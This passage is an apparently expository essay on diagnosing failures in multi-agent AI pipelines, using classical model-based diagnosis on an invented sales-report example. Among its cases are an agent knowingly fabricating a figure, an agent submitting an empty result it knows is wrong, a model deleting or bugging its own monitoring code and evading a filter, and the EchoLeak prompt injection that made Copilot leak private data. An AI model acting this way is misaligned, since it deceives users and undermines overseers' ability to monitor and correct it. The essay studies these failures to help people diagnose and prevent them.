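# Attributing failures in multi-agent AI pipelines to misalignment, incapacity or environment

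## One failed pipeline, three possible explanations

When a group of AI agents fails at a task, the cause may be misalignment (an agent was trying to do something else), incapacity (an agent was unable to do its part) or environment failure (there was a problem with the tools, data or instructions the agents had to work with). These causes call for different repairs but can produce the same wrong result. In engineering, formal diagnosis has addressed a related problem since 1987, offering ways to compute the smallest sets of faulty parts that would explain a malfunction. Early work dealt with electronic circuits, whose parts have no goals, but an AI agent may have goals or at least behave as if it does, so an investigator also has to consider what the agent was trying to do.

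*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses "agent" to mean an AI system that carries out tasks by interacting with the world on its own. Most current agents consist of a language model plus scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts, passes its output to tools such as a browser or database, and returns the results to the model. A pipeline is several agents and tools that pass work to one another to complete a task.

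A trace records the messages, tool calls and any written reasoning from one run of a pipeline. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including the scaffolding, because a fault in the code between model and tool can look like a fault in the model. The written reasoning is the most direct evidence of motive, but it is also the least trustworthy part of the trace because it does not always match the process that produced the action.

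### The sales report

This example pipeline is invented and deliberately small. A company uses four agents and one tool, a database connection (D), to total two sales figures. Retriever R reads the figures through D and saves them. Analyst A adds the saved figures. Writer W puts the total into a report. Checker K compares the report with the figures that R saved, and approves or rejects it.

The ledger correctly lists 40 and 60. The report gives a total of 90, and K has approved it. The investigator starts with those facts and has not yet opened R's saved file.

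K's approval may not be a second failure, because K never sees the ledger. If R saved 40 and 50, then 90 is the right total of the saved figures, and K did its job properly even though the report it approved was wrong. If R saved 40 and 60, then A or W made a mistake and K missed it.

Suppose the file contains 40 and 50. There are at least three possible explanations. D may have returned an out-of-date 50 from a cache, a temporary store of earlier answers, and R copied it faithfully, which is an environment failure. R may have received the correct page but taken the second figure from the wrong column, with no sign of an error, which is incapacity. Or the second query may have timed out, and R made up a plausible 50 while aware that the user wanted the recorded figure, which is misalignment. All three leave the same two numbers in the file and lead to the same report and approval.

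### What the agent knew

The wrong column and the invented figure differ in what the system knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. If the system did not know that the harm would follow, the failure is a mistake. The 2026 post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* applies this distinction to model forensics, the investigation of why a model took a concerning action (some researchers call it model incrimination), but uses the user's intent instead of the developer's. In a company's sales pipeline the two will usually coincide, but they conflict when a user asks for something that the developer forbids.

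A "mistake" in this sense is broader than incapacity. Shah and colleagues trace mistakes to a lack of capabilities or of information, and the distinction is important for a pipeline. In their example, an agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns the line out by overloading it. The explanation is incapacity if the agent had the maintenance records but could not interpret them, and environment if nobody gave it the records.

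The three explanations can therefore be put as follows.

- **Misalignment:** an agent acts against what its user or developer intended, and does so knowingly.
- **Incapacity:** an agent tries to do what they intended, but lacks the skill, knowledge or understanding to do it.
- **Environment failure:** the cause lies outside the agents, in tools, data, permissions, unclear instructions or an impossible task.

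A cause is "outside the agents" only if it is outside all of them. A wrong figure from R is just bad input to A, but R is also an agent, so the investigator still has to explain R's error.

It is not obvious what it means for a language model to "know" something, and Shah and colleagues use a very broad definition. They ask whether the harm had an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that is therefore present in the system or its training. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier, to detect it in the model's internal activations. An extrinsic reason is a factor in the external world. If an assistant jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. This definition counts a system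 as misaligned even if training has led it to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is right. The invented sales figure is also misalignment under a much narrower definition, because in that case R registers the user's wish and goes against it.

Other authors drop the condition of knowledge. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, counts any divergence from what developers or users intended as misalignment, including a chatbot's recommendation to walk to the car wash. The blog essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* also counts hallucinations, arguing that training rewards a model for guessing and not for admitting ignorance. A reader of the essay objected that if every deviation from ideal behaviour counts, ordinary buggy software is misaligned too. That seems right, at least for diagnosis, because a label that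 fits every failure cannot help anyone choose between explanations. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses "inter-agent misalignment" in another sense, to mean poor coordination between agents, whatever each of them intended.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, comes closer to the narrow sense in one respect, because it treats an inefficient or unsuccessful action as aligned if it is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal. But its definition also counts an agent as misaligned when it obeys instructions that an attacker planted on a web page, even if the agent mistook them for the user's.

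EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real counterpart to that last situation. Outside researchers reported to Microsoft that an email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They classify both as "cognitive errors", which covers doing the intended task badly and doing an unintended task. That is reasonable for a first sorting of incidents, but it leaves motive open. They write that to go further, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the documentation of Copilot's defences.

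Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to say that a model acted knowingly. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, asks authors to list two to five rival explanations, such as role-play, confusion or loss of capability, and to avoid the language of intent unless they have causal evidence about the mechanism. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, also warns that confusion can produce an alarming action, but it accepts a lower standard. Because nobody has ground truth about why a model acted, it relies on independent experiments that support the same explanation. Someone running a sales pipeline on a commercial model can probably meet only the lower standard. Listing rival explanations takes almost no effort and is worth doing in any case.

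### Cases on the border

Unclear instructions belong to the environment by definition, but the agent may also be at fault. Suppose the company asked for "the sales figures" and the ledger holds both gross and net sales. R picks net. A better agent might have asked which was meant, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents know when to ask for help. So the same run can contain an environment failure (the vague request) and an incapacity (R did not notice that it was vague). Unclear instructions can also make a failure look like misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one specified tool and disobeyed when that tool turned out to be corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but the behaviour disappeared once the instructions covered what to do if the tool did not work.

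Impossible tasks, which researchers now build on purpose, raise a similar difficulty. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) makes requests depend on private information that the agent cannot reach, adds contradictory constraints, or removes a tool and then demands its use. It compares the result to a request for tea where there is no cup. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) takes a more empirical approach. It runs a task with various agents, finds the tools that every successful run used, and removes them. It does this because breaking a tool may leave the task hard but still possible, since agents may find another way to complete it.

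Even if the task really is impossible, that explains only why the agent failed, not why it acted as it did next. R could report that the second figure is unavailable, and then no agent is at fault. It could keep querying a dead connection without grasping that success is out of reach, which is incapacity. Or it could submit something it knows to be wrong. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failure traces, records a case of this last kind, in which Claude reasoned explicitly that a database task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. The benchmark puts this under "alignment", together with cases where agents redefine the goal at the outset without recognising it. On the narrow definition, only the knowing submission could count as misalignment, and it would be a mild case because an empty result hides much less than an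 invented figure would.

An agent may also competently pursue a goal it learned wrongly, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this as a case where a model has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour in a new situation fits a different goal. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* illustrates it with an imaginary military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them, and the child was wearing one.

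Shah and colleagues count failures like the hat shooting as misalignment, because the cause lies in the system and its training. Whether it is misalignment in the narrow sense depends on whether the drone also represents that its operators would object, and we cannot tell that from the shooting alone. The boundary with incapacity is also blurred. Suppose R was trained on ledgers whose newest entry was always in the last row, and it now flawlessly fetches the last row from a ledger that puts the newest entry first. One can describe this as a wrong goal (fetch the last row) or as missing knowledge (how this ledger is laid out), and a single wrong figure fits both descriptions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) makes the general point that the two are often hard to distinguish in realistic settings, partly because a wrong goal may itself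 lead to failures of capability.

### Why the answer matters

Telling the explanations apart matters in practice because each calls for a different repair, and the wrong repair may do nothing or make things worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused (it may have been trying to make the program faster), a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the deletion was intentional subversion, the model will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, apply the same reasoning to a coding agent that has put a bug into its own monitoring software.

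In the sales pipeline, the simple block might be a rule that rejects any saved figure without a matching reply from D. If R guessed after a timeout because it thought guessing was acceptable, it would stop when the rule rejected its figure. But if R meant to pass off an invented figure as real, it might also forge the reply, provided its permissions allowed it. The rule would not catch an error caused by the stale cache, because in that case D did reply, but with the wrong number.

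Making the agent more capable is the natural remedy for incapacity, but it can backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its actions' consequences. A better model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the agent judges outcomes by a skewed standard, it also lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

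Mistaking an environment failure for an agent's failure is less dangerous and mostly wastes effort. In *LiveAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on real-world tasks, some runs failed because a website had shut down or a tool could not read audio or video, although the agents had planned the steps correctly. Retraining the agents would not fix either problem. Other failures are harder to attribute. In some runs, agents reached the right government website but could not find the subpage with the data. *LiveAgentBench* attributes this to missing background knowledge about the site, though poor site design might also explain it.

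### Which part, what kind, who answers for it

Someone who asks "What went wrong?" may want to know where the failure occurred, why it happened, or who or what is to blame. The usual research term, failure attribution, covers identifying the agent, the step or the cause responsible for a failed run, so people can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

Locating a failure means naming the component that failed, such as R rather than A. This does not identify the kind of failure, since R could have misread a column or invented a number. Some failures also cannot be located in any one component. *Global Coherence* (2026), subtitled "When Every Agent Is Right and the Team Is Still Wrong", studies teams that fail although each member's work is correct on its own terms. In its experiments, giving the missing piece of shared state an owner removed these failures, while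 varying how the models ran did not. Shah and colleagues use a related category, structural risks, for harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls.

Misalignment, incapacity and environment failure can each explain a pipeline's failure, and more than one can apply. The invented 50 required both a timeout and an agent that would make up a number. The main reason to explain a failure is to prevent it from happening again, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also gives as the main goal of incident analysis. Ezell and colleagues say their categories serve this purpose, and they advise analysts to place a cause that fits two categories in the one that best helps to find a remedy. The most useful place to intervene may be a part of the pipeline where nobody did anything wrong.

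Blame is a separate question from where a failure occurred and what kind it was. If D served a stale figure, the failure is in D and is environmental, but a database connection can't be held responsible. The administrator who set the cache to refresh once a week might be, and so might the engineer who had K check the report against R's file instead of the ledger. Deciding between them requires knowing who had agreed to keep the data current and who knew that K would never see the ledger, and a complete trace of the run may contain neither fact.

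## 1987: finding the smallest sets of faulty parts

In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, presented a general method for working out which parts of a system could have caused a malfunction. The method needs only a description of how the system should behave and an observation that contradicts it. Other diagnostic programs of the time, such as the medical system MYCIN, relied on experts' rules of thumb about which faults usually produce which symptoms. Reiter's method suits a newly built pipeline because nobody has had time to learn how the pipeline usually fails.

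### Describing the pipeline in logic

Reiter's theory has three ingredients. The system description (SD) is a set of logical sentences about how the parts behave and connect. The components are a fixed, finite list of the parts that might fail. The observations (OBS) are logical sentences that record what somebody saw.

The description uses a special predicate, AB(c), which means that component c is abnormal. Every rule about a component's behaviour carries the condition that the component is not abnormal, written ¬AB(c). For the invented sales report, with its database connection D and its agents R, A, W and K, the rules are:

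- If ¬AB(D), D returns the two figures in the ledger.
- If ¬AB(R), R saves the two figures that D returned.
- If ¬AB(A), A outputs the sum of the saved figures.
- If ¬AB(W), the report gives A's total.
- If ¬AB(K), K approves the report exactly when its total equals the sum of the saved figures.

The investigator observes that the ledger holds 40 and 60, the report gives 90, and K approved it. She starts by assuming that every component works. If that were true, the report would give 100, so at least one component must be abnormal. Reiter appeals to parsimony and drops the assumption for as few components as the evidence requires. Declaring all five abnormal would also restore consistency, but it would explain very little.

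### Conflicts and minimal diagnoses

A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all have worked normally, given what somebody observed. Formally, {c₁, …, cₖ} is a conflict set if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₖ)}

is inconsistent. A conflict set is minimal if no smaller conflict set lies inside it. The sales report has two minimal conflicts.

- **{D, R, A, W}.** If D and R are normal, the saved figures are 40 and 60. If A is normal too, its total is 100, and if W is normal, the report gives 100. It gives 90.
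- **{D, R, K}.** If D and R are normal, the saved figures again add up to 100. If K is normal, its approval means that the report gives 100 as well. This argument does not depend on A or W at all.

There are no others. If D is abnormal, it could have returned 40 and 50, and the four agents could all be normal. The same goes for R, which could have saved 40 and 50 by itself. So every conflict contains both D and R, and if those two are normal, a contradiction can arise only through K or through A and W together.

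A diagnosis, in Reiter's definition, is a minimal set Δ of components such that

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ}

is consistent. In other words, one can suppose that everything in Δ is abnormal and everything else is normal without contradicting the evidence. Many later authors use "diagnosis" for any set that restores consistency and call Reiter's sets minimal diagnoses.

Reiter's central theorem is that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets, where a hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. A set of suspects can account for the evidence only if the components outside it can all be normal together, which means that those components do not form a conflict set. Adding components to a conflict set always gives another conflict set, so the components outside must not contain one either. This holds exactly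 when every conflict set includes at least one suspect. If no suspect can be dropped without violating this condition, the suspects are a minimal diagnosis.

For the sales report, the suspects must therefore include a member of {D, R, A, W} and a member of {D, R, K}. D and R each belong to both sets, so {D} and {R} are minimal diagnoses. A minimal diagnosis with neither D nor R must include K to cover the second set and either A or W to cover the first, which gives {A, K} and {W, K}. In each pair, A or W got the total wrong and K approved it.

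We can check the list by working backwards. Stern, Kalech and colleagues showed in *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis* (2012) that the minimal conflicts are also the minimal hitting sets of the minimal diagnoses. Any set that hits {D}, {R}, {A, K} and {W, K} must contain D and R, plus either K or both A and W. The smallest such sets are {D, R, K} and {D, R, A, W}, the two conflicts we started with.

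### Building the hitting-set tree

In a larger system, nobody starts with a list of conflicts. A theorem prover or other consistency checker has to find them, and each call may take a lot of computation. Reiter's procedure therefore looks for conflicts and diagnoses together by building a tree.

Each node of the tree stands for a set of suspects, which is empty at the root. The checker tests whether all the other components could be normal. If it finds a conflict among them, at least one member of that conflict must also be a suspect, so the procedure adds a branch for each member. If it finds no conflict, the current suspects are a diagnosis. The tree grows one level at a time, and the procedure closes any node whose suspects include a diagnosis it has already found.

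| Suspects | Assumed normal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | D, R, A, W, K | Conflict {D, R, K}: branch on D, R and K |
| D | R, A, W, K | No conflict: {D} is a minimal diagnosis |
| R | D, A, W, K | No conflict: {R} is a minimal diagnosis |
| K | D, R, A, W | Conflict {D, R, A, W}: branch on D, R, A and W |
| K, D | not checked | Closed, because it contains {D} |
| K, R | not checked | Closed, because it contains {R} |
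| K, A | D, R, W | No conflict: {A, K} is a minimal diagnosis |
| K, W | D, R, A | No conflict: {W, K} is a minimal diagnosis |

This takes six calls to the checker. If the checker had returned {D, R, A, W} first, the tree would have had a different shape but the same four diagnoses.

*A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, 1989) identified and repaired a mistake in the published procedure. Reiter allowed the checker to return conflicts with unnecessary members. Under one rule, when a later conflict is a proper subset of an earlier one, the procedure deletes the branches for the surplus members and everything below them. Under another, it closes a node whose suspects match those of an existing node. Each rule is reasonable, but together they can make the procedure miss a diagnosis.

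Greiner and colleagues give an example with the conflicts {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}. The procedure starts its tree from the conflict {a, b} and finds the diagnosis {a, b} by following branch a and then branch b. When it reaches the same pair through b and then a, it closes that node as a duplicate. Further down branch a, the checker returns {b}, which shows that a was unnecessary in the first conflict. The procedure then deletes branch a, which removes the only open copy of {a, b} and leaves only the other minimal diagnosis, {b, c}.

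The correction replaces the tree with a directed acyclic graph in which both paths lead to one shared node, so deleting one path leaves the node reachable by the other. Greiner and colleagues also specify that when a node loses branches, it takes the smaller conflict as its new label, a step that Reiter discussed in the text but omitted from the algorithm. The error affects neither the theorem about hitting sets nor the sales-report tree, where the faulty rule is never used because both conflicts are minimal.

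Computing the diagnoses is a more lasting problem. Reiter wrote the theory in first-order logic, for which no procedure can decide consistency in every case, and put the word "algorithm" in quotation marks for that reason. Boolean circuits and simple arithmetic avoid this difficulty, but finding every diagnosis can still be slow. Stern and colleagues point out that it requires finding the minimal conflicts and their minimal hitting sets, and that both problems are NP-hard (nobody knows a method that is fast in every case). In their example, a system has 1,000 components and its smallest diagnosis has five members. A brute-force search would first have to rule out about 41 billion sets of four.

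This isn't a problem with five components, but an investigator may want to treat each step of a run as a component. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected failed agent runs of up to 130 steps. A run of 130 steps has 8,385 pairs of steps and 357,760 triples. Since the tree grows level by level, the investigator can stop after the single faults or the pairs, but will then miss any larger sets. Single faults are especially easy to spot, because they are the components that belong to every conflict.

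### What the diagnoses leave open

Under the four diagnoses, D or R alone could have caused the wrong report, whereas A or W could have done so only if K also failed. {D} is the only diagnosis that involves no agent, so the method separates a fault in the database connection from a fault in the agents as competing explanations, but it does not show which is correct.

It also does not explain why an agent failed. If R's file contains 40 and 50, only {D} and {R} remain, but the misread column and the invented figure are both written AB(R) in Reiter's notation. The rule for R describes only what R does when it is normal, so an abnormal R may do anything. Misalignment and incapacity therefore give the same diagnosis. Reiter's logic allows extra sentences that list the ways a component can fail, and researchers soon used this to give each kind of fault its own description.

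A further limit is that the theory can attribute a failure only to components on a fixed list. Reiter acknowledges that it therefore cannot handle bridge faults, in which two parts of a circuit connect by accident. Many environment failures raise the same problem. For example, the list does not include the company's request, so if the request did not specify gross or net sales, the blame will probably fall on R. One can add the request as a sixth component, with the rule that a normal request identifies the right figures. R's rule would then depend on the request, which would become a minimal diagnosis by itself. But someone has to think of adding it, and the same is true of permissions and the scaffolding code between the agents.

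### Contracts for agents

The sales pipeline is easy to describe because its agents only copy, add and compare. If W had to write a commentary on the quarter instead, many different texts would be acceptable, and nobody could write a rule that picks out exactly those. As Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, a conventional function's code fixes its behaviour, so other parts of the program can rely on its specification. But a model's behaviour varies between runs and depends on the text it receives, so a specification holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

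A contract is a partial substitute for a full description. In software engineering, it sets conditions on what a component may receive and pass on. A contract for the commentary might require that every figure in it also appear in R's file. In Reiter's framework, the rule would be that if W is not abnormal, its output meets the contract. Any conflict that follows from this rule is sound, as long as a normal agent always meets the contract.

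Weaker rules produce fewer conflicts, which can change the diagnosis. Suppose the only rule we can write for K is that it must answer "approve" or "reject". K can then approve anything without breaking the rule, so the conflict {D, R, K} disappears and the minimal diagnoses become {D}, {R}, {A} and {W}. A and W now each appear able to explain the failure alone, and K is in none of the minimal diagnoses, even though it must also have failed if A or W is to blame.

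Real contracts are often this incomplete. Weng and colleagues studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. One AI agent read a description of each call's purpose, without seeing the code, and worked out which constraints the call needed. Another extracted the constraints in the code. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after them, 63% of the expected constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of the calls satisfied their whole contract. One coding agent checked that a model's reply contained Python code before running it, but not that anyone had approved running it. If it ran code without approval, an investigator who relied on the existing checks would find no violation.

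Contracts can also help distinguish an agent's failure from a failure in its environment. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) divide each contract into an assumption about what the environment supplies and a guarantee about what the agent does when that assumption holds. Their checker reports a problem with the environment if the assumption fails, and a violation by the agent if the assumption holds but the guarantee fails.

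A contract of this kind for R might assume that D answers both queries, and guarantee that the saved figures match the answers. It would catch the misread column. But if the second query timed out and R invented a figure, the assumption would fail, R would have no obligation to meet, and the checker would report only an environment failure. Catching the invention requires a second contract, with no assumption, that forbids R to save any figure D did not return. A stale answer from D would still pass unless another check compared it with the ledger. Xiao and colleagues also count other agents' actions as part of an agent's environment, so a failed assumption for A may mean that R made a mistake.

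Their contracts do work well for rules about the order, number and content of tool calls. On 571 agent records, 97% of those the checker flagged were unsafe, and it found 87% of the unsafe ones. The cases it missed depended on meaning rather than procedure. But a violation may not explain why a run failed, since the same violation can be common in successful runs. In another of their tests, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against sending the user text and calling a tool in the same turn in 97 to 99% of the customer-service tasks it completed successfully.

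Other 2026 systems therefore treat violations as evidence for a later judgement. Barke and colleagues generate checks from tool specifications, any available policy document and the trace itself. For example, when a shopping assistant reports 11 available T-shirt options, a check counts the options in the tool's reply. A language model then decides which step was critical, and may override the checks. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines whether each agent faithfully used the information it received. It cites Reiter as an influence, but its final diagnosis can name any step, including one that passed every check, because a local error may be corrected later or have no effect.

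Reiter's components are either normal or abnormal, but a good agent may meet its contract on most runs and break it on a few. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) therefore uses a probabilistic definition of meeting a contract. This is more realistic for language models. However, a single breach no longer proves that the agent is abnormal, and Reiter's conflicts depend on that inference.

None of these systems computes conflict sets and minimal diagnoses for a pipeline. No published study appears to use Reiter's full method to decide whether failures in language-model agents come from misalignment, incapacity or the environment.

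### Diagnoses, causes and repairs

A minimal diagnosis is a hypothesis about which components were abnormal, whereas an actual cause is an event in a particular run that made a difference to the outcome. The basic counterfactual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different if the event had not happened.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, May 2026) shows how to express consistency-based diagnosis in terms of actual causality. The outcome is the contradiction between model and evidence, and the things one can change are the assumptions that components are normal. A component is a counterfactual cause if dropping the assumption about it alone removes the contradiction. It is an actual cause if dropping that assumption removes the contradiction after one has also dropped the assumptions about certain other components,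 called its contingency set, and dropping only those others does not. For models that leave abnormal behaviour open, Bertossi states that a component is an actual cause with minimal contingency set Γ exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis whose other members are Γ. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + |Γ|), where Γ is its smallest contingency set.

In the sales report, D and R each have a responsibility of 1, while A, W and K each have 1/2. All five components count as actual causes, even though four of them may have worked perfectly. The scores therefore describe how the investigator could make sense of the evidence, not each component's share of the blame. Bertossi also notes that a purely logical model does not distinguish causes from effects. The statement that the report's total equals A's total does not show which one determines the other, whereas a causal model would include an arrow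 from A to the report.

Even when the investigator knows exactly what happened, a minimal diagnosis can include more faults than would have needed repair to prevent the failure. Suppose A added 40 and 60 to get 90, and K approved the result. The minimal diagnosis is the pair {A, K}, because neither fault alone fits the evidence. Yet each fault was a cause, and repairing either would have prevented the failure, since correct addition would have produced a correct report and a proper check would have stopped the wrong one.

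*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) makes a similar distinction with a forest fire. If the fire needed both an arsonist's match and a lightning strike, each was a cause, because removing either would have prevented the fire. If either was enough to start the fire, removing only one would not have prevented it, and under the modified definition the match and the lightning are parts of a single joint cause. So when faults cause harm only in combination, repairing any one of them is enough, but when each fault could cause the harm alone, they all have to be repaired.

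Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, look for these sets of repairs by experiment. They replace selected messages in a failed run with correct versions, rerun everything that follows, and record every smallest set of corrections that leads to success. The later steps must be rerun because a correction can change what other components do. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) criticises an earlier method for not fully accounting for such effects when it substitutes correct behaviour. In the sales pipeline, for example, if R's file is corrected, A's total must be recomputed.

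Li and colleagues recovered every smallest set of repairs in 90 simulated workflows and in 24 runs with a small language model. Replaying one correction at a time missed all the repairs that required two. But they had planted the errors, so they had a correct version of each message, which an investigator of a real failure usually lacks. They also assumed an accurate map of how the messages depended on one another. When they hid 10% of the links in the simulated workflows, the rate of complete recovery fell from 100% to 55%.

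Joint faults also show a weakness in the preference for small diagnoses. Reiter objected to a rival theory that accepted only the diagnoses with the fewest faulty parts. On the sales report, that theory would keep {D} and {R} and discard {A, K} and {W, K}, though both pairs are plausible. Reiter's definition keeps them because neither contains a smaller diagnosis. But Reiter still judged single faults more likely than multiple ones, on the grounds that components normally fail independently.

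Agents in a pipeline often do not fail independently. Suppose D times out in one run in 100, and R invents a figure in half of those runs and in no others. Both fail in one run in 200, but multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would give only one run in 20,000.

Yet {D, R} is not a minimal diagnosis, because {D} and {R} can each explain the wrong report alone. Adding the dependence to the model, as a rule that an abnormal D always makes R abnormal, does not help. The rule eliminates {D}, which requires R to be normal, but {R} remains a diagnosis, so {D, R} is still not minimal. The replay method of Li and colleagues has a related gap, since it does not test pairs in which one event leads to the other.

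This may not matter to someone who only wants to prevent the false report, since either a reliable database or an agent that reports when a figure is missing would have been enough. But an investigator who knows only that D was faulty could accept {D} as the whole explanation, repair the database, and leave in place an agent that invents figures. The pair {D, R} becomes the only minimal diagnosis once the trace shows that D returned nothing for the second query and that R saved 50 anyway, because each component is then known to have broken its own rule.

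## 1987 to 1989: naming kinds of fault and choosing the next test

Reiter's method leaves the investigator of the sales report with four minimal diagnoses, {D}, {R}, {A, K} and {W, K}, and no guidance on which is likeliest or what to check next. In the same year, de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, described a program that deals with both problems. Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and they tried out their General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) on digital circuits. GDE also derives its diagnoses from conflicts. It then gives each diagnosis a probability, and uses the probabilities to choose a probe, which here means an extra observation or test that helps to tell rival diagnoses apart. (The classifiers that read a model's internal activations are also called probes, but they are a different thing.)

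### How likely is each diagnosis?

GDE needs to know how often each component fails, which for a circuit can come from the manufacturer or from experience. For the sales pipeline, we will invent the rates: 0.05 for D, 0.02 each for R, A and W, and 0.10 for K. GDE assumes that components fail independently. The prior probability of a diagnosis is therefore the product of the failure rates of its members and the success rates of everything else:

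- {D}: 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.0424
- {R}: 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.0164
- {A, K}: 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0018
- {W, K}: the same as {A, K}

These add up to about 0.0624. Dividing each by that total gives posterior probabilities of about 0.68 for {D}, 0.26 for {R} and 0.03 for each pair. K is the least reliable component, but it probably worked this time, because a faulty K explains the wrong report only if A or W also failed.

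The calculation makes two simplifications. It considers only the four minimal diagnoses, which account for about 86% of the probability, although 27 of the 32 possible sets of faulty components fit the evidence. It also ignores how well each diagnosis predicts the evidence. When a diagnosis makes no prediction about an observation, GDE's full version treats every possible value as equally likely. A faulty K might have rejected the report, so the full rule halves the weight of the two pairs, and {D} and {R} rise to about 0.70 and 0.27. De Kleer and Williams report that leaving out this correction rarely changes the number of measurements needed.

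### Entropy and the choice of probe

To compare probes, GDE uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If the diagnoses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain. Four equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 2 bits, and the four for the sales report have about 1.18 bits, because {D} is already much more likely than the others.

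The investigator doesn't know in advance what a probe will show, so GDE averages over the possible results. If probe x can give the results v₁, v₂ and so on, the expected entropy afterwards is

Hₑ(x) = Σ p(x = vₖ) H(x = vₖ)

where H(x = vₖ) is the entropy that would remain after result vₖ. The best probe is the one with the lowest expected entropy. De Kleer and Williams also found a shortcut. If every diagnosis predicts a definite result, the expected drop in entropy equals the entropy of the result itself, so there is no need to work out what would remain in each case. (If some diagnoses predict nothing, one has to subtract a correction.) A good probe is therefore one whose result is hard to guess beforehand.

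| Probe | Possible results | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Query D again | Wrong figures if {D} (0.68); right figures otherwise (0.32) | 0.91 bits |
| Read R's saved figures | They add up to 90 if {D} or {R} (0.94); to 100 otherwise (0.06) | 0.32 bits |
| Read A's total | 100 if {W, K} (0.03); 90 otherwise (0.97) | 0.19 bits |

Querying the database is by far the best choice. If it returns wrong figures, {D} is the only minimal diagnosis left. If it returns the right ones, the probability of {R} rises to 82% and that of each pair to 9%. The investigator would learn much less from checking R's file, the natural place to look first, because they can already be fairly sure that it contains the wrong figures.

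The query yields 0.91 bits only if a faulty D repeats its mistake when the investigator asks again. De Kleer and Williams explicitly exclude intermittent faults, but a stale cache may refresh before anyone looks at it. If a faulty D had only an even chance of repeating its error, the query would yield about 0.25 bits and R's file would become the better probe. Even after a correct reply, {D} would still be the leading diagnosis at 51%. Reading a log of D's original replies would yield the full 0.91 bits whether or not the fault persists.

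The same principle applies to longer chains. De Kleer and Williams consider four inverters in a row, components that each turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. If the final output is wrong and all four are equally suspect, the best place to measure is the middle. If the first inverter is more likely to fail than the others, measuring just after it is better. An investigator with a long pipeline can search for the first bad handover in the same way, although this works less well if the agents talk back and forth.

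### When to stop

De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate's probability reaches a threshold such as 90%, and that the threshold should be higher if a wrong diagnosis would be costly. In one of their examples, a 90% threshold would have led to the wrong diagnosis. They gave every part in a circuit of three multipliers and two adders a 1% chance of failure, then broke one multiplier and one adder so that the two faults cancelled out at one of the outputs. After measuring both outputs and one internal value, GDE gave a 94% probability to a fault in the other adder, which was working. After two more measurements, it gave the actual pair of faults a 97% probability.

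An engineer who stopped at 90% would have replaced a healthy part. De Kleer and Williams call this fault unusual, which is true if parts fail independently. But faults in a pipeline can be linked, like the timeout and the invented figure, and GDE may then assign a high probability to a diagnosis too early. De Kleer and Williams say that extending the method to dependent faults is possible but would require a great deal of data.

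### Giving each fault a name

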